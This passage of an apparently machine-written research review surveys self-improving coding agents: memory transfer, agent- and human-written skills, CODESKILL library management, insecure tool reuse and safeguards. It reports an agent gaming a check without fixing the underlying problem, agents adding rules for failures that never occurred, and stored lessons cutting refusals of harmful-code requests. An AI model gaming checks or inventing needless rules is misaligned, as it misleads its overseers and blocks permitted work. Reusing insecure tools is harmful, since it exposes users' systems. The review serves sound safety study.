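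Scores are also a poor measure of how fast an agent improves. An agent that starts at 20% and halves its failures every round would go to 60%, 80% and then 90%. Its gains shrink from 40 points to 20 and then 10, although it removes the same share of its failures each time. And a jump from zero to 50% can come from a one-line fix to the output format. A better measure would be how many tokens an improver needs to produce a given gain from a given starting agent.

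Researchers could run such a test with the DGM-H's archives by taking the meta agents from iterations 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of a run and giving each the same working grader and token budget. Five repeats of each would use about 550 million tokens if every repeat used as many as an original 50-iteration run. If later meta agents produced steadily larger gains, the agents would be getting better at improving agents. If the gains jumped once and then levelled off, the first run would have fixed a weakness in the original meta agent without starting a process in which each improvement leads to further ones.

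## When does reusing earlier tools and lessons do harm?

Reusing a stored tool or lesson does harm when it doesn't fit the new task or was faulty to begin with. Average scores can hide these losses when gains on other tasks outweigh them. Some faults, such as security holes, may not affect the score, so an agent can pass them on to every descendant.

### Lessons from other kinds of coding task

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well stored lessons carry over between kinds of coding work. It used six benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, Polyglot, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2, ReplicationBench (reproducing results from astrophysics papers) and MLGym-Bench (machine-learning research). GPT-5 mini first attempted the tasks without memory and turned its attempts into memories. On each benchmark, the agent could draw only on memories from the other benchmarks.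 The harness chose three that seemed relevant and added them to the prompt.

The memories came in four formats:

- A trajectory contains the commands the agent ran and their output.
- A workflow contains a goal and the commands that mattered most for reaching it.
- A summary describes the task and explains why the attempt succeeded or failed.
- An insight is a short piece of general advice that leaves out file names and similar details.

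The table shows how many tasks the agent solved in at least one of three attempts. The counts are worked out from the published percentages.

| Memory | Tasks solved out of 491 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | 52.3% |
| Trajectories | 262 | 53.4% |
| Workflows | 264 | 53.8% |
| Summaries | 268 | 54.6% |
| Insights | 275 | 56.0% |

The 3.7-point gain with insights amounts to 18 tasks, slightly more than one standard error if we ignore the pairing of tasks. The average success rate of a single attempt, which is closer to ordinary use, rose by only 1.9 points. Two other models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder, also improved, by 2.6 and 1.8 points over three attempts. The benefit is therefore probably real but small.

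Kim and colleagues conclude that more abstract memories transfer better. The ranking of the formats fits this conclusion, but the formats differ in more than abstraction. For example, the harness selected trajectories by comparing task descriptions, but selected memories in the other formats by comparing them with a short plan for the new task.

A second test used only insights. A model tried to guess the original task from each insight, and the researchers compared the 30% of insights whose tasks were easiest to guess with the 30% whose tasks were hardest to guess. The agent averaged 52.3% across three benchmarks with the first group and 53.4% with the second. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to be conclusive.

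The insights mostly helped with working habits, such as inspecting files before editing them, making small changes and following the required output format. GPT-5 sorted the cases where memory turned a failure into a success, and attributed only 5.5% of the benefit to a remembered algorithm.

### What carried over and what did not

One insight from LiveCodeBench was to check small fixes with a few quick tests written in a shell command. The agent followed this advice while repairing Django, a Python web framework, and solved a task that it had failed without memory. The advice works equally well for a competition problem and a large project.

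A workflow from an exercise in R was too specific. The workflow was to write a complete solution into a single new file. When the agent copied this method in a C++ exercise about ages on different planets, it overwrote the supplied files without checking their structure, and failed. The method only works if the existing files contain nothing the agent needs to keep.

General advice can also do harm. Leaving out details makes a lesson easier to apply to other tasks, but the agent is also more likely to misread it. One insight was to check that the necessary data and models exist before starting a resource-intensive experiment. In a task that required training a program to navigate a maze, the agent used this advice as a reason to do a short trial run instead of the full training, and failed.

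Kim and colleagues found three common problems in tasks that the agent solved without memory but failed with it. Some memories looked relevant but led the agent to make false assumptions. Others led it to run superficial tests that made it too confident, or to follow good practices that didn't suit the task.

With trajectories, the number of Terminal-Bench tasks solved fell from 28 to 24, and the number of MLGym tasks solved fell from 8 to 7. With insights, GPT-5 mini's total didn't fall on any benchmark. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the totals don't show how many individual tasks failed because of the memories.

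Having a model choose the best three of 20 candidate memories, or rewrite the memories for the new task, worked less well than selecting memories by simple text similarity. On three benchmarks, the two methods averaged 59.8% and 60.8%, compared with 63.0% for text similarity and 58.4% for no memory. Kim and colleagues suspect that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task what the agent will need to know.

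### Skills written by agents and by people

In many coding products, a skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or examples. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including software engineering, finance and natural science. Skills that people supplied raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness.

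For three of these combinations, the researchers also had agents write their own skills. One agent examined the task and wrote skills for that type of work, but was told not to solve it. A fresh agent with the same model then attempted the task using those skills.

| Model and harness | No skills | Agent's own skills | People's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
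| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' own skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points. *SoK* reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier edition of the benchmark. The size of the loss therefore seems to depend on the procedure and the models, but there was no average benefit in either edition.

Bad advice explains only part of the loss. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini sessions that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never mentioned its skills, so their content can't have affected the result. Missing runs would explain at most about three points of the loss with Gemini and one with the others, even if they all counted as failures. Much of the loss with Codex and Gemini therefore remains unexplained, unless agents used their skills more often in the other sessions. With Claude Code, writing the skills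 sometimes used up time or context that the agent needed for the task.

The clearest example of bad advice comes from a task about calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan. An agent's skill included a firm warning that the coordinates were in millimetres, and two runs that followed it got a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre interpretation as well, which makes the example less convincing.

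The clearest success isn't good evidence of reuse either, because the skill contained the answer to that one task. The task was about a web page whose layout kept shifting, and the skill listed the exact components at fault and the labels that the tests would check.

This experiment is only a rough guide to self-improving agents, because the agents it tested wrote their skills before anyone had attempted the task, whereas DGM and SelfSearch agents build their helpers after reading records of earlier work. The benchmark also favours human-written skills, since the researchers chose them from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

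Skills written by people lowered average success on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some recommended an elaborate method where a simple one would do, some replaced a better approach the model would have chosen on its own, and some required software the agent couldn't debug. The largest declines were 7.4 percentage points, or four of 54 runs, so chance may explain some of the declines.

Agents also have trouble choosing between skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks to compare agents that were told to load the right skills with agents that had to choose for themselves. Success fell substantially as the choice became harder, even though the right skills were still available.

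### Learning what to keep, merge and delete

An agent might avoid some of these problems by managing its library better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CODESKILL*, a separate team from the one behind SkillsBench, trained a small model to do this for a coding agent. It works in four steps:

1. **Extraction.** The manager reads the records of one or more attempts and writes a skill, or skips them if they contain nothing reusable. Some skills describe a strategy for a whole task, while others apply only after a particular event, such as a certain error message.
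2. **Evolution.** The manager compares an existing skill with new attempts, especially failed ones, and revises its instructions or the conditions for using it.
3. **Maintenance.** The manager looks up similar skills in the library, then adds the new skill, merges it with an old one or drops it.
4. **Use.** The harness finds skills that match the task or the latest event and puts them in the coding model's prompt.

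The coding model's weights stay fixed, but the manager's weights change. It first learned to imitate decisions by GPT-5.4 mini, then went through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results. The reward for writing or revising a skill is

*R* = *λR*_Q + *R*_A × *R*_E.

*R*_Q is another model's rating of the skill's quality, and *λ* is the weight given to that rating. *R*_E is the coding agent's score on a task with the skill, minus its average score without it. *R*_A measures how closely the agent followed the skill, from 0 to 1.

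Suppose the agent solves a task in one of four attempts without the skill, and then succeeds with it. *R*_E is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the agent mostly followed the skill, with an *R*_A of 0.8, the skill receives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 in addition to its quality rating. If the agent ignored the skill, *R*_A is zero and the skill gets no credit for the success. *R*_E can also be negative, which gives the manager an incentive to avoid harmful skills.

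However, decisions to add or drop a skill depend only on the quality rating from another model, so the manager does not learn from how deletions affect later tasks.

Li and colleagues tested CODESKILL on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2 and EnvBench, which asks agents to install what a project needs to run. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the coding model, average success rose from 29.3% to 40.4%. The table gives the total number of tasks solved, calculated from each benchmark's percentages.

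| Version | Tasks solved out of 385 | Skills in the library |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 140 | 0 |
| Extraction only | 174 | 1,252 |
| Extraction and evolution | 179 | 1,252 |
| All steps, including maintenance | 182 | 676 |

The full gain of 42 tasks is about three standard errors. It includes a rise from 22 to 31 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2, which was not used in training. Training the manager also mattered, because the same small model solved only 144 tasks when it managed skills with fixed prompts. GPT-5.4 mini solved 165 in that role, just over one standard error behind CODESKILL.

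Most of the gain came from extraction. Maintenance, which merges and deletes skills, added only three tasks to the gain, so it is unclear whether it improves results. But it removed nearly half of the library with no apparent loss, which makes the remaining skills easier to search and inspect.

The test was also more favourable than ordinary use. The manager built its library from attempts at the test tasks, although for each task the harness excluded every skill built from that task. This kept an agent from reading its own earlier answer, but tasks from the same project may still share useful details. A stricter test would present tasks in order and let the agent use only skills from earlier ones.

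### Tools that work but aren't secure

A stored tool can work well on the task it was built for but be unsafe on the next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested this with 25 pairs of similar tasks, each based on a known type of security weakness. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to build a tool. Carelessly reusing that tool on the second task could be unsafe.

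For example, an agent might build a tool that unpacks an archive into a folder without checking the archive's file paths. That is fine for the original task, but it is dangerous to reuse the tool on an untrusted archive, whose paths could point outside the folder.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent's actions in the second task were safe. Across eight models, the share of unsafe cases averaged 65.5% and ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself to 76% for GPT-4o. The tool was insecure in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was secure but the agent used it without a necessary check. Even a scan that caught every insecure stored tool would therefore have missed almost half of the unsafe cases.

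With only 25 cases per model, each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. More importantly, the study had no control in which agents did the second task without a stored tool. The results show that agents often reuse tools unsafely, but they don't show that reuse makes agents less safe, because new code might have been just as insecure.

Shao and colleagues measured how often an agent refused requests to write harmful code before and after it stored lessons from ordinary programming. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B and built up its memory over three rounds on SWE-bench Verified. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. When the prompt described the memories as references and told the agent to judge the current situation independently, the rate rose to 66.9%. A comparison with unrelated notes of the same length would help show whether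 the lessons themselves caused the drop.

### Why inherited faults matter more

An agent that writes new tools for every task, like Live-SWE-agent, loses its faulty tools when the task ends. In the DGM or SelfSearch, an agent's descendants all inherit its faulty tools and keep them until some agent notices the fault. Systems that share discoveries between lineages can spread faults the same way.

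Small faults are hard to remove by selection. Suppose a helper causes an agent to fail 2% of the tasks it would otherwise solve. If the agent solves half of its tasks, the fault lowers its score by one point, which is too small to detect reliably when the standard error on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points. Ten independent faults of this size would lower success from 50% to about 41%, but they could be spread over many generations of code by then. A security fault might not lower the score at all.

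A self-improving agent also uses its own tools to repair itself. If its viewer sometimes leaves out lines, it could leave out the ones that contain the bug. Agents can still fix such bugs, as SelfSearch's DeepSeek agents did with a search tool that hid the matches it found.

False lessons can spread too. The DGM-H's memory file contains an acceptance rate labelled as a rejection rate. Zhou and colleagues describe a study, *Phantom Guardrails*, in which agents in 15 of 60 runs added lasting rules to their harness because of failures that had never happened. Such a rule may do little damage, but every later agent has to work around it.

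Deleting a faulty skill may not undo all the harm it caused. In another study that Zhou and colleagues cite, collecting skills without selection helped at first but then lowered performance. Removing the skills that had caused the harm recovered only part of the loss, because later skills had copied their mistakes. A third study found that text from a malicious skill could likewise survive in later skills after researchers removed the original.

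### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Researchers use several measures to limit these risks, but they have tested few of them by comparing runs with and without the measure.

| Measure | What it limits | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing, which isolates the agent from other systems | Damage outside the experiment | Used with the DGM and DGM-H, but not compared with runs without it |
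| Evaluator outside the editable code | Direct changes to the scoring | Used in the same systems, also without a comparison |
| Held-out tests | Gains that suit only the search tasks | Part of the DGM's gain on Polyglot disappeared on the full benchmark |
| Logged changes | Faults that are hard to trace | SelfSearch agents found and repaired a faulty search tool by reading logs |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Lasting damage from a bad change | Removing harmful skills recovered only part of the loss in one study |

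A sandbox protects other systems while the agent improves itself, but it doesn't make the resulting tools safe to use elsewhere. Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach is also sensible, but the agent may still find a way to do well on a poor test. One DGM agent raised its score on a check without fixing the underlying problem. People therefore need to look at what an agent changed as well as its score.

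Of these measures, held-out tests best show whether a change helps on new tasks, but they detect only the faults they test for. For example, a tool that unpacks archives insecurely will still pass tests that use only ordinary archives. Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting separately how many tasks an updated agent gains and loses, since a good average can hide many losses.

Shao and colleagues propose scanning a new tool for security problems before an agent stores it, and checking it again each time the agent reuses it in a new setting. The second check is important because the tool itself was sound in many of their unsafe cases. They didn't test either step.

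Researchers tested a warning for agents that adopt code from the internet. Without it, Qwen3-235B refused only 7.3% of projects that contained hidden malicious code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 2.7%. With a short instruction to assess each project and refuse unsafe ones, the rates rose to 69.0% and 68.5%, but the agents still accepted about three in ten malicious projects.

Some products already make stored lessons easier to check. According to Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI holds new memories and skills for review before using them. GitHub Copilot records the source of each stored fact about a project and checks the fact against the current code. These descriptions don't show how many errors the features prevent.

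A faulty change is easiest to undo when nothing else depends on it. If the fault appeared in generation 2 and someone finds it in generation 9, restoring generation 1 also discards seven generations of useful work. Removing only the fault preserves that work, but someone then has to find every copy of it and every later change that relied on it. Good logs make this search possible, but it may still be slow.

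Researchers could test these measures cheaply with SelfSearch. They could put a known, harmless fault in the starting agent, then count how many generations keep it and check whether it spreads to new tools. They could then repeat the search with automatic scans, human review or access to older versions. At about $4 to $7 per search, 20 runs would cost less than $150, not counting the reviewers' time.
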